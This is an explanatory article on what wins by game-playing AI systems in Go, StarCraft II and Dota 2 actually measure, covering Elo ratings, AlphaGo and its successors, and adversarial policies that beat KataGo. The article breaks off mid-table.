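# Games as tests of intelligence: what Go, StarCraft and Dota results measure in machines and people

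## How a game result is turned into a measurement

Board games and video games are among the oldest tests in artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers have a program play people or other programs, then judge its ability from its wins and losses. Researchers who study human decisions use the same kind of record, including who won, the players' ratings and the moves they made. In both fields, a result alone supports only a narrow conclusion. A program that beats a Go champion has shown that it can win at Go under the conditions of that match. Any wider claim, about how it decides or how intelligent it is, needs further argument.

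Researchers were using games to study machine intelligence before AI was a field. Alan Turing worked out a procedure for choosing chess moves before he had a computer to run it on, so he did the calculations with pen and paper. Arthur Samuel later wrote a checkers program that learned by playing against itself. Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, explains that these pioneers wanted to know whether a computer could do something that seemed to require intelligence. His own reasons for choosing games were more practical. He had planned to build robots that learned from their mistakes, but found that each robot would need thousands of attempts lasting a few minutes each and would usually break down before finishing them, whereas a simulated board game runs at millions of moves per second.

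Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, give a fuller list of the advantages of games. A game has an objective measure of success and runs the same way in every laboratory. Its designers made it hard for people, so researchers cannot quietly adjust the difficulty to suit an algorithm. Popular games also have many keen human players, whom the game's own servers have often ranked already (StarCraft II sorts its players into seven leagues, from Bronze to Grandmaster). The drawback is that a game is what Cohn, in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, calls a "closed world", in which a short tutorial can describe everything except how to play well.

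### Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the chain comes off the board. Players score points for the area they control at the end, and White receives a few extra points, called komi, for moving second. The player with the higher score wins. Both players can see the whole board, and the game involves no luck.

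Go and chess are difficult for programs because they have too many possible sequences of moves to check them all. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced DeepMind's program AlphaGo, reports about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game for Go, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. That makes roughly 10^360 possible sequences for Go and 10^123 for chess.

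StarCraft II is a war game played in real time, with no turns. In the usual one-against-one form, each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units), gathers two kinds of resource, constructs production buildings and raises an army. The winner is the player who destroys all of the opponent's buildings. The game has imperfect information because players normally see only the parts of the map where they have units (the "fog of war"), and must send a unit to see what the opponent is building. Early choices, such as which buildings to construct, may bring no benefit until the armies meet much later. Speed also matters, and people typically make between 30 and 300 actions per minute (APM), while professionals often exceed 500 in bursts.

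In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete to destroy the ancient, a structure inside the enemy base. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities and earns gold by fighting "creeps", computer-controlled units that march out from both bases. Players spend the gold on items that make their heroes stronger. Dota 2 also has fog of war, though teammates share what they see. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that made about 20,000 decisions in a typical game.

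| | Go | StarCraft II | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical length | about 150 moves | a few minutes to an hour | about 45 minutes |
| Options at each decision | about 250 | 10^8 or 10^26, depending on the interface | 8,000 to 80,000 for OpenAI Five |
| Hidden information | none | most of the map outside one's own units' sight | the map outside the team's sight |
| Time pressure | a clock; in AlphaGo's first formal match, one hour and then 30-second periods | continuous; the game updates 16 or 22.4 times a second | continuous; OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times a second |

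In the row on options, the figure of 10^8 for StarCraft II comes from the 2017 paper, which counted what a player could do with a point-and-click interface. The figure of 10^26 comes from Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues' paper on DeepMind's program AlphaStar, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AlphaStar could give an order to any subset of its units in one step. An estimate for the original StarCraft is 10^50. Most of the spread probably reflects how each author defined an "action", and many of the options are near-duplicates, such as sending a soldier to one spot or to the spot beside it. These numbers are good evidence that exhaustive search is hopeless, but much weaker evidence about how hard it is to choose well.

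### What the programs are made of

Most programs that play these games combine a few standard parts, including a policy and a value estimate. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each possible action in a situation. In Go, it might give 40 percent to one point on the board, 15 percent to another, and almost nothing to most of the rest. A value estimate predicts the final result from a given position, often as a win probability.

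Researchers can train a policy by supervised learning from human games, training it to predict the moves people made. Reinforcement learning instead makes actions more likely when they lead to reward, such as winning. Its training games often come from self-play, in which the program plays against itself or its earlier versions.

Tree search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. In AlphaGo, the policy narrows the search to a few promising moves, and the value estimate makes it shallower, because the program can judge a position without playing it out to the end. OpenAI Five did not search this way and drew each action directly from its policy.

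### The Elo formula

A rating is a number estimated from wins and losses that predicts how often one player beats another. Arpad Elo devised the best-known system for chess. It gives each player a single number $R$, and the prediction depends only on the difference between two players' numbers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

With equal ratings the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. If A is 200 points ahead, the exponent is −0.5, and 10^−0.5 is 0.316, so A should win 1/1.316 of the games, or 76 percent. A lead of 400 points makes the exponent −1, which gives 1/1.1, or 91 percent. The chess site Lichess puts the same thing as odds: 400 points means ten to one, and 200 points about three to one. (In chess a draw counts as half a win, so strictly the formula predicts a share of the points.)

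The 400 in Elo's formula is a convention. Course notes from the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) suggest that Elo wanted a gap of 200 points, which American chess already used as the width of a class of players, to mean a 75 percent score. A 75 percent score corresponds to odds of three to one. The formula gives odds of the square root of ten, or about 3.16, to one, which Elo apparently thought close enough.

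After each game the system moves both ratings by a fraction of the surprise. If $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, then

$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K\,(S - P)$$

where $K$ is a constant, 16 or 32 in Elo's own version. With $K$ at 32, a player who is 200 points ahead gains about 8 points for winning and drops about 24 for losing. If that player really does win 76 percent of the time, the gains and losses cancel and the rating settles.

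A rating predicts results within one pool of players, and its zero point is arbitrary. In one set of AlphaStar experiments, zero was the strength of a bot that never acts. Silver and colleagues fixed their Go scale by giving Fan Hui, the European champion, his published rating of 2908. A rating of 1,500 on one of these scales can't be compared with 1,500 on the other. MMR, the rating on StarCraft II's online ladder, and TrueSkill, which OpenAI used for Dota 2, also express a player's strength as one main number.

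Two older programs show why the number of games matters. IBM's Deep Blue, which combined very fast tree search with expert-written evaluation rules, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, a year after an earlier version lost to him 2–4. By Elo's formula, a 3½–2½ score corresponds to a lead of just under 60 points, but six games are far too few to distinguish that lead from no lead. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro at IBM trained by self-play, lost a 40-game series to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Although TD-Gammon lost, its result is arguably better evidence of near-equal strength. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) recounts both cases and adds that TD-Gammon's choices changed how people play several opening rolls.

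### Three players in a cycle

Elo's formula predicts results even for pairs who have never met. If A beats B in 70 percent of games and B beats C in 70 percent, the formula multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C about 84 percent of the time. Real results may not fit this pattern. They are non-transitive when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, but C usually beats A.

Rock, paper and scissors each win half their games against the other two, so all three get the same Elo rating, and the Elo formula predicts an even contest in pairings whose outcome is certain. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) explains why by proving that, with enough games, Elo ratings stop moving exactly when each player's predicted total of wins matches the actual total. The rating therefore reflects how much a player wins but not whom the player beats. It also depends on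 who else has entered. If a second scissors joins the pool, rock wins two thirds of its games instead of half, so its rating rises although rock has not changed.

The same paper gives an example from Go with three programs: a version of AlphaGo that relied on its value network, a version that relied on its policy network, and the commercial program Zen.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction |
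|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. When Balduzzi and colleagues gave each program two extra numbers to describe cyclic effects, the predicted favourite was correct in all three. The evidence for this example is weaker than the table suggests. The results come from the AlphaGo paper, where the 95 percent interval for the value version's win rate against Zen runs from 12 to 77 percent. Zen may therefore not have been the stronger of the two, in which case there was no cycle. The mechanism doesn't depend on this example, but a handful of games is too few to prove that this cycle existed.

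*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) cites reports of cycles in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a general picture in which strategies differ in overall strength, represented by the top's upright axis, and form cycles at any given level of strength, represented by its width. If this is right, a large rating gap is fairly safe evidence of who would win, but a small one could easily mislead.

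Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the formula's assumptions on eight sets of results, including those of 426,000 human Go players and 22,000 StarCraft players. The assumptions failed in all eight. This doesn't prove that all eight contain cycles, because the model can also fail when players have a clear order of strength but their win rates don't follow Elo's curve. Elo still predicted results well. On a measure of error where lower is better and giving each player a 50% chance scores 0.693, Elo scored 0.571 for StarCraft, while a plain tally of each pair's past results scored 0.675.

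The reason is a shortage of data. The StarCraft players averaged 39 games each, so most pairs had never met and there were few results to tally. In simulations with many more games per player, the richer models did better than Elo on data that broke its assumptions. Elo works well on a ladder with thousands of players. A laboratory tournament among ten programs usually doesn't have this shortage, because there are only 45 pairings and the researchers can play each one hundreds of times. There is no good reason to publish ratings from such a tournament without the full table of who beat whom.

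Elo remains the default rating system even though it cannot represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) lists this among several well-known drawbacks and notes that researchers still use Elo for game-playing programs and for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between language models' answers. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) points out that Elo ratings also use only head-to-head outcomes and contain no information about the task.

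### Four claims that a result might support

A rating can be perfectly accurate and still not measure the ability that people take it to measure. Psychologists who design tests use the term validity for the degree to which a score measures that ability. In a car-racing competition that Togelius describes, validity fell while scores improved. In the early years, the best entries used evolution to train a neural network that kept the car on the track. Later winners hand-coded the steering and used learning only to memorise the shape of the track. The competition remained a sound measure of how well programs drive but became an increasingly poor measure of how well they learn to drive.

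Games make this problem worse because they mix abilities together. Volz and Naujoks (2020) observe in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* that a game does not map clearly to single abilities, such as reacting quickly or predicting an opponent. They recommend choosing several tasks that share only the ability of interest, and varying how much of it each task demands. A match against a champion meets neither recommendation, but it can still be evidence for some claims, four of which people tend to confuse with one another.

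The most modest claim a game result can support is about strength against known opponents. Wins and ratings measure this directly if there are enough games and the conditions are recorded. The choice of opponents also matters. StarCraft II has ten levels of computer opponent, and the top three cheat, with extra resources or a view of the map that a player would not have. But these opponents follow fixed rules, and Vinyals and colleagues call them easily exploitable, so a perfect record against them would show little about how a program would do against people.

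Saying that a program resists exploitation is a stronger claim than saying it has a high average result. Exploitability is how badly a player loses to an opponent built or trained to find its weaknesses. A player with a high average can still be exploitable. If strategies beat one another in a cycle, a player may beat nearly everyone and still lose every game to one rival. Measuring exploitability requires opponents who can study the program and play it again. AlphaStar played its ranked games under an anonymous account, and its developers acknowledge that this set-up does not directly measure how the program would fare under repeated play. Berner and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their victory over the Dota 2 world champions, and opened OpenAI Five to the public partly to see whether creative opponents could beat it consistently.

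A game result doesn't show whether a program makes decisions as people do, since two players can get the same result in very different ways. The evidence has to come from whether the program makes the same choices and mistakes as people in the same positions. Silver and colleagues noted that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match with Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, and suggested that its more selective approach was "perhaps closer to how humans play". They may be right, but AlphaGo's 5–0 score in the match is not evidence either way.

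The broadest claim drawn from a game result is that the player has general intelligence, which formal definitions treat as performance across a very wide range of problems. One game is a tiny sample of that range. Togelius points out that classic board games consist of turn-based moves of a few predictable pieces on a grid, and simple programs already play chess better than any human. Cohn adds that game-playing research usually leaves out vision and language. Canaan and colleagues argue that no contest between a person and a machine could fairly settle whether the machine has human-level intelligence. Togelius is more hopeful about games. He helped design a competition in which programs play ten video games that only the organisers have seen, so that nobody can tune an entry to a particular game in advance.

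## AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs played like strong amateurs. In October 2015 AlphaGo, developed by the Google-owned company DeepMind, became the first program to beat a professional Go player on the full board without a handicap. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Its successors learned without them, and eventually planned moves without using the rules in their search. Comparing these programs gives some idea of how much the victories depended on knowledge supplied by people.

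### Training on human games, then on self-play

Silver and colleagues started with about 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, an online Go site, all from games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan (the top amateur grades there). They trained a 13-layer network to predict the move the player made in each position. On positions held back from training, the move the network rated most likely matched the human one 57.0 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier work. They also trained a far simpler policy that matched the human move only 24.2 percent of the time. It chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the network took 3 milliseconds, and the search uses it to play positions out to the end.

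A policy that predicts people's moves well doesn't necessarily win. The team therefore copied the network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward $z$ of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The training then adjusted the network's weights $\rho$ after each move $a_t$ in position $s_t$ according to

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

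AlphaGo's self-play training raised the probability of every move the winner made and lowered the probability of every move the loser made. The method is crude because it also rewards the winner's mistakes, but those errors tend to average out over more than a million games. After a day of training, the new policy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original. It also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead.

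The value network, which predicts the winner from a position, was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share a result, so a network trained on complete human games memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues solved this by generating 30 million games of self-play and taking one position from each, which brought the error to 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions.

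### One simulated line through the tree

AlphaGo's search, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, consists of many simulated lines of play from the current position. For each move $a$ in a position $s$, the program stores the policy's probability $P$, the number of visits so far $N$, and the average evaluation $Q$ of the lines that went through that move, where −1 is a certain loss and +1 a certain win. At each step a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

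$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

The second term is a bonus for moves to which the policy gives a high probability but which the search has seldom tried. The bonus shrinks as a move is visited more often, so the evaluations eventually matter more than the policy's initial probabilities. The constant $c$, which scales the bonus, was 5 in the match with Fan Hui.

Suppose the search has run 100 simulations and three moves are worth considering (the numbers are invented):

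| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | −0.30 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The next simulation plays B, although A has looked better so far. The program then chooses the opponent's reply by applying the same rule from the opponent's side. In this example, the reply leads to a position that is not yet in the tree, so the simulation stops there and the program evaluates the position in two ways. The value network gives 0.30. The fast policy plays the game out once and AlphaGo loses, which counts as −1. AlphaGo gives the two equal weight, so the evaluation is −0.35.

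The program now updates every move along the line. B has 26 visits, its average drops from 0.05 to 0.03, and its total falls to 0.59. A's total is still 0.60, so the next simulation will try A. When the thinking time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a high average from only a few visits may be a fluke. (The real program waited until a move had about 40 visits before adding the position after it to the tree.)

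AlphaGo played better when the probabilities $P$ came from the network trained only to imitate people than when they came from the stronger network trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Human games therefore still influenced which moves AlphaGo examined during its matches.

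Search contributed much of AlphaGo's strength. The full single-machine version had an Elo rating of 2890, which dropped to 2416 without the value network and to 2177 without the fast playouts. The policy network alone, with no search, rated 1517. Elo's formula gives a player rated that far below the full version about one win in 2,700 games. The policy network is the part of the program that most resembles the intuition commentators often saw in AlphaGo's play, and on its own it was only as good as a decent amateur.

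### Five games against a champion

DeepMind tested AlphaGo against programs and people under quite different conditions.

| Opponent | Version | Time limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five other Go programs | single machine | 5 seconds a move | 494 wins in 495 games |
| Fan Hui, formal games | many machines | 1 hour, then three 30-second periods | 5–0 |
| Fan Hui, informal games | many machines | three 30-second periods only | 3–2 |
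| Lee Sedol | improved, many machines | 2 hours, then three 60-second periods | 4–1 |
| Top professionals, January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | online games | 60–0 |

The tournament against other programs is the cleanest measurement. The single-machine version of AlphaGo was rated 961 points above its best rival, Crazy Stone, and extra hardware can't account for most of that lead. AlphaGo had eight graphics processors when its rivals had none, but a version that ran on many machines, with more than twenty times the hardware, was rated only 250 points above the single-machine version. AlphaGo also won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it a four-stone handicap.

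Fan Hui chose the time limits and agreed in advance that only the formal games would decide the match. Silver and colleagues used all ten games, which AlphaGo won 8–2, to estimate his rating relative to the programs.

AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol doesn't by itself prove that it was the better player. If two players are equally strong, a given player wins at least four of five games about 19 percent of the time, and all five once in 32 matches. The 95 percent interval for AlphaGo's true win rate runs from 28 to 99.5 percent, which means it could have been anywhere from 160 Elo points weaker than Lee to 900 points stronger.

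However, five games are enough to rule out a very large gap. Crazy Stone rated 1929 on the scale that put Fan Hui at 2908, so a program of Crazy Stone's strength should beat him about once in 280 games. Its chance of winning five in a row is less than one in a trillion. The 5–0 result showed that AlphaGo was far stronger than earlier programs, which was the main point in dispute in 2015.

These calculations assume that the games are independent and that the odds are the same in each, but a human opponent learns between games. Lee lost the second game and won the fourth, although both began with the same 11 moves.

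Master's 60 online wins are much stronger evidence. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes Master as a later version of AlphaGo with a better network and training method. With no losses in 60 games, the 95 percent interval for its win rate starts at 94 percent, which corresponds to a lead of almost 500 Elo points. Master was almost certainly stronger than the professionals it played. The games don't show how it would have done against someone who had months to look for its weaknesses, and researchers later trained opponents that beat KataGo, a strong program of the same type.

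### Moves 37 and 78

People often cite two moves from the match with Lee as evidence of creativity, one by the program and one by Lee.

In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who was commentating, called it "creative" and "unique". Most professionals would not have considered it, and Lee took unusually long to reply.

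The move can be called creative because it was new to experts, looked good to them, and can't have been simple imitation. AlphaGo's policy was trained to predict human moves, so a move that people rarely play starts with a small bonus in the search. It gets many visits only if the lines that follow it turn out well.

On the sceptical reading, AlphaGo applied the same formula to move 37 as to every other move, and the surprise reflects human habits. AlphaGo also maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by twenty points. Some of its moves were therefore bound to look odd to commentators who count territory.

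Much of this disagreement is about whether "creative" describes a move or the process that produced it. If it describes the move, the main uncertainty is how good move 37 was. The professional An Younggil called it "rare and intriguing", but he also called Lee's answer "exquisite" and thought control of the game shifted several times afterwards. Commentators chose this move from about 500 AlphaGo played in the match, and they knew the program had made it. When AlphaGo later played a move in the same game that looked like an obvious mistake, An suggested it might better be seen as "a declaration of victory". A fairer test would show experts unusual moves from many games without telling them who played each one or who won.

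Lee's move 78 in the fourth game raises a similar problem. He was losing when he wedged a stone into the centre of the board. Gu Li, another leading professional, called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it. AlphaGo replied badly but still estimated its chance of winning at 70 percent. Eight moves later that estimate fell sharply, and the program played a run of very bad moves and eventually resigned.

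Neither a top professional nor AlphaGo expected Lee's move 78, which makes it about as strong as evidence of human creativity from a single game can be. But Lee won partly because AlphaGo answered the move poorly, so the result doesn't show whether it would have worked against the best reply. The commentator David Ormerod thought AlphaGo's mistake came from a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search, which spends little time on lines that look unpromising and can miss an important one. If he was right, move 78 is also evidence about exploitability. A program that had won its first three games could misjudge a position badly, and its win estimate had not indicated the danger.

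### Dropping the human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, used no human games. Its single network started with random weights and had two outputs, a policy $p$ and a value estimate $v$. The network's only input was the stones on the board over the last eight positions and whose turn it was. The 2016 version of AlphaGo had also received hand-designed features, including whether a "ladder", a long zigzag chase across the board, would capture a chain.

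The training loop relies on the fact that a network with search plays better than the same network without it. In each position of a self-play game, the program ran 1,600 simulations, guided by its current network. The share of visits that each move received gave a new set of probabilities $\pi$, which were usually better than the network's own. The program chose its move from $\pi$, finished the game and recorded the winner $z$. The training then adjusted the network to reduce

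$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the winner. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player went on to win ($z = 1$), the penalty is 0.64. The second term penalises the network when its move probabilities differ from the search's visit shares. If the search gave 70 percent of its visits to one move and 30 percent to another, while the network assigned them probabilities of 40 and 60 percent, the penalty is 0.79. It would fall to its minimum of 0.61 if the network matched the search. The last term discourages large weights $\theta$, which reduces memorisation.

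Every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55 percent, it replaced that network and generated the next self-play games. The improved network made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with 4 of Google's TPU chips, while the older version used 48. A larger network that trained for 40 days then beat Master 89–11.

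These scores don't isolate the effect of training without human games, because the network had changed too. In a separate comparison, Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and that combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Master is a closer comparison because it shared AlphaGo Zero's architecture and training algorithm. But Master also kept the hand-designed features and fast playouts, so the 89–11 score can't be credited to the absence of human games alone. The match does show that a program trained without human games can be stronger than any that had used them.

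Silver and colleagues also trained the same type of network only to predict the human moves in the KGS games, then tested both networks on games between professionals.

| Network | Predicted the professional's move | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

AlphaGo Zero predicted professionals' moves less accurately than a player trained on human games, but it was better at predicting who would win those games, and it beat the human-trained player within its first day of training. In the 2016 work, small gains in predicting human moves had gone with large gains in strength. That relationship evidently holds only up to a point, since a model that imitates people better can be a much weaker player.

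Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". A gap of three to five percentage points is modest support for this, since the program still chose the professionals' move about half the time. The order in which it learned is more suggestive. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later preferred previously unknown variations, some of which professionals then adopted. Yet it learned to handle ladders, one of the first things a human beginner learns, only late in training.

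### What the programmers built in

The AlphaGo Zero paper describes the program as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long argued that minds need a good deal of structure before they can learn, objects that the slate was far from blank. He treats cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience.

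AlphaGo Zero did not learn its tree search. Its programmers supplied that, along with the rules, the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position produces an equivalent one. The network's convolutional layers detect the same patterns everywhere on the board, a useful assumption in Go. Marcus points out that DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had no tree search and no built-in rules, and infers that AlphaGo Zero's extra structure explains part of its success.

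He also argues this structure ties the program to one version of one game. A person who knows Go can play on a smaller board, try to lose on purpose, or say whether the position is symmetrical. He says AlphaGo Zero would probably need retraining from scratch for a new board size or goal, and there was no evidence it could apply anything it learned in one game to another.

Silver and colleagues themselves state that DeepMind built the rules, the scoring method, the grid-shaped input and the symmetries into AlphaGo Zero. The phrase "without human knowledge" in their title goes too far, but the narrower claim that the program needed no human games or Go strategy holds up.

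DeepMind's own papers also support Marcus's point about transfer. In the 2016 handicap games, Silver and colleagues had to use non-standard rules because they had trained the value network only for games in which White receives 7.5 extra points (komi). A human player adjusts immediately when the komi changes. AlphaGo Zero's policy has 362 outputs, one for each point of a 19-by-19 board and one for passing, so the network cannot run on a smaller board without changes.

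Two later programs removed some of the built-in knowledge. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced, played Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same algorithm and nearly identical settings. It made no use of symmetry. In 100-game matches at one minute a move it had these results:

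| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero reached this level in Go without built-in symmetry, though such knowledge could still help a program. AlphaZero trained on 21 million games, while its opponent, AlphaGo Zero, trained on 4.9 million, so more experience may have made up for less built-in knowledge. Marcus's four-part picture allows for that trade-off.

 

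Aske Plaat's book *Learning to Play* (2020) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a program can be both "general *and* strong". That description fits the learning method, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, and the one that learned chess could not play Go. Marcus's point about transfer therefore still applies to each trained player.

MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), went further by replacing the rules used in the search with a model that the program learned from play. One part of the network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third predicts the policy and the value from each hidden state.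 The search runs through these predicted states, which need not correspond to actual board positions as long as they lead to accurate predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also beat R2D2, the previous best Atari program, in 42 of 57 Atari games. During training on the board games, the game software still applied the rules, determined the winner, and gave MuZero the legal moves in the current position. MuZero had to learn what would happen beyond that position. The abstract's statement that it achieved its board game results "without any knowledge of the game rules" therefore needs some qualification.

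Marcus predicted that a system able to handle both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing systems had. MuZero handled both with less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero, which counts against his prediction. But it kept the tree search that he considered essential, and it added a structure for learning a model. Marcus had also thought that tree search had little value in Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that more search during training led to much better scores in Ms. Pac-Man, although extra search during play helped only slightly across the Atari games.

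DeepMind trained both AlphaZero and MuZero from scratch for each game. It did not test either program by changing the board, the rules or the goal after a network had learned to play.

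## Weak opponents that beat the strongest Go programs

DeepMind tested AlphaZero and MuZero against opponents that were also trying to play good Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) instead trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download. Their program loses to beginners, but it won over 97 percent of its games against KataGo, which was playing well above the level of any human.

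### How strong KataGo is

KataGo is an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019. It learns and plays much like AlphaGo Zero. Wu sped up the learning with additions such as an output that predicts who will own each point of the board and an input that marks stones a ladder could capture. Volunteers now supply the computing power for its training, and many professionals use it to analyse their games.

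KataGo's strength depends on how many visits (simulated lines of play) its search makes before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 network plays like a weak professional without search, at about 2740 Elo, and passes the best humans at around 128 visits. They estimate its rating at 4500 with 512 visits, when the top human was rated 3845. By Elo's formula, that person would win about one game in 44.

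These estimates are indirect. The team started from the program ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. They then used games between programs to estimate KataGo's strength, assuming that Elo differences add up from one program to the next. That assumption is awkward because the paper's main finding is a cycle of who beats whom, and Elo differences don't add up around a cycle.

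A match in July 2026 gives more direct evidence. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo three times with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to a Chinese newspaper report (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). Shin had five hours per game plus 30-second overtime periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game badly but won the next two, the last by 11½ points (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but if the best player in the world needs two stones to compete with KataGo, the program is very probably stronger on even terms.

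### Training against a frozen copy

The attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any player, but it had a copy of KataGo that never changed. Wang and colleagues could feed any position into that copy's network and see the output, though they could not see the network's weights.

AlphaGo's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way AlphaGo does, which would mislead an attacker that plays nothing like KataGo. So when the search reached KataGo's turn, the attacker drew a move from KataGo's policy. The attacker learned only from its own moves, since the goal was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

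The attacker's network started with random weights, and a random player almost never beats KataGo, so the team first trained the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved to a stronger version each time the attacker was winning more than half its games. Once the attacker could beat KataGo's latest network playing without search, they gave KataGo more and more search, up to 131,072 visits a move.

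The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, since a game of Go ends when both players pass. It held one corner and left stray stones in the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, passed as though it had won, but under the scoring rules in use, the stray stones meant that most of its territory didn't count. The attacker won 99.9 percent of these games. KataGo had trained on these rules and its settings specified them, but the wins can still look like a technicality because people would normally agree to remove the stray stones as dead. The trick almost stopped working once KataGo searched with 16 visits a move.

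The team then blocked the trick by preventing KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. The team trained a second attacker against it, and that attacker found a much more serious weakness.

### The ring

An expert on the team analysed one of the second attacker's wins move by move. The attacker opened so badly that before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90 percent. At move 20 the attacker began building a small group in one quarter of the board that a good player would normally consider dead. KataGo surrounded the group with a large chain of stones that connected back to itself in a loop.

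From move 74, the attacker slowly built a second wall outside this ring, trapping it between the stones inside and outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won easily with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere and lost the whole ring. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, then collapses, often one move before the capture.

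In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later defence experiments, KataGo's developer suggests that rings are too rare in self-play for KataGo to learn them well, and that what it learns from fights between ordinary groups doesn't carry over. An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the idea that the shape itself causes the error. They changed the colour of one stone in a position from a real game, which broke the ring. The score moved by at most a point, and the best next moves and the fate of every group stayed the same, but the network's evaluation changed dramatically.

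More search helps KataGo, but less than one might hope:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
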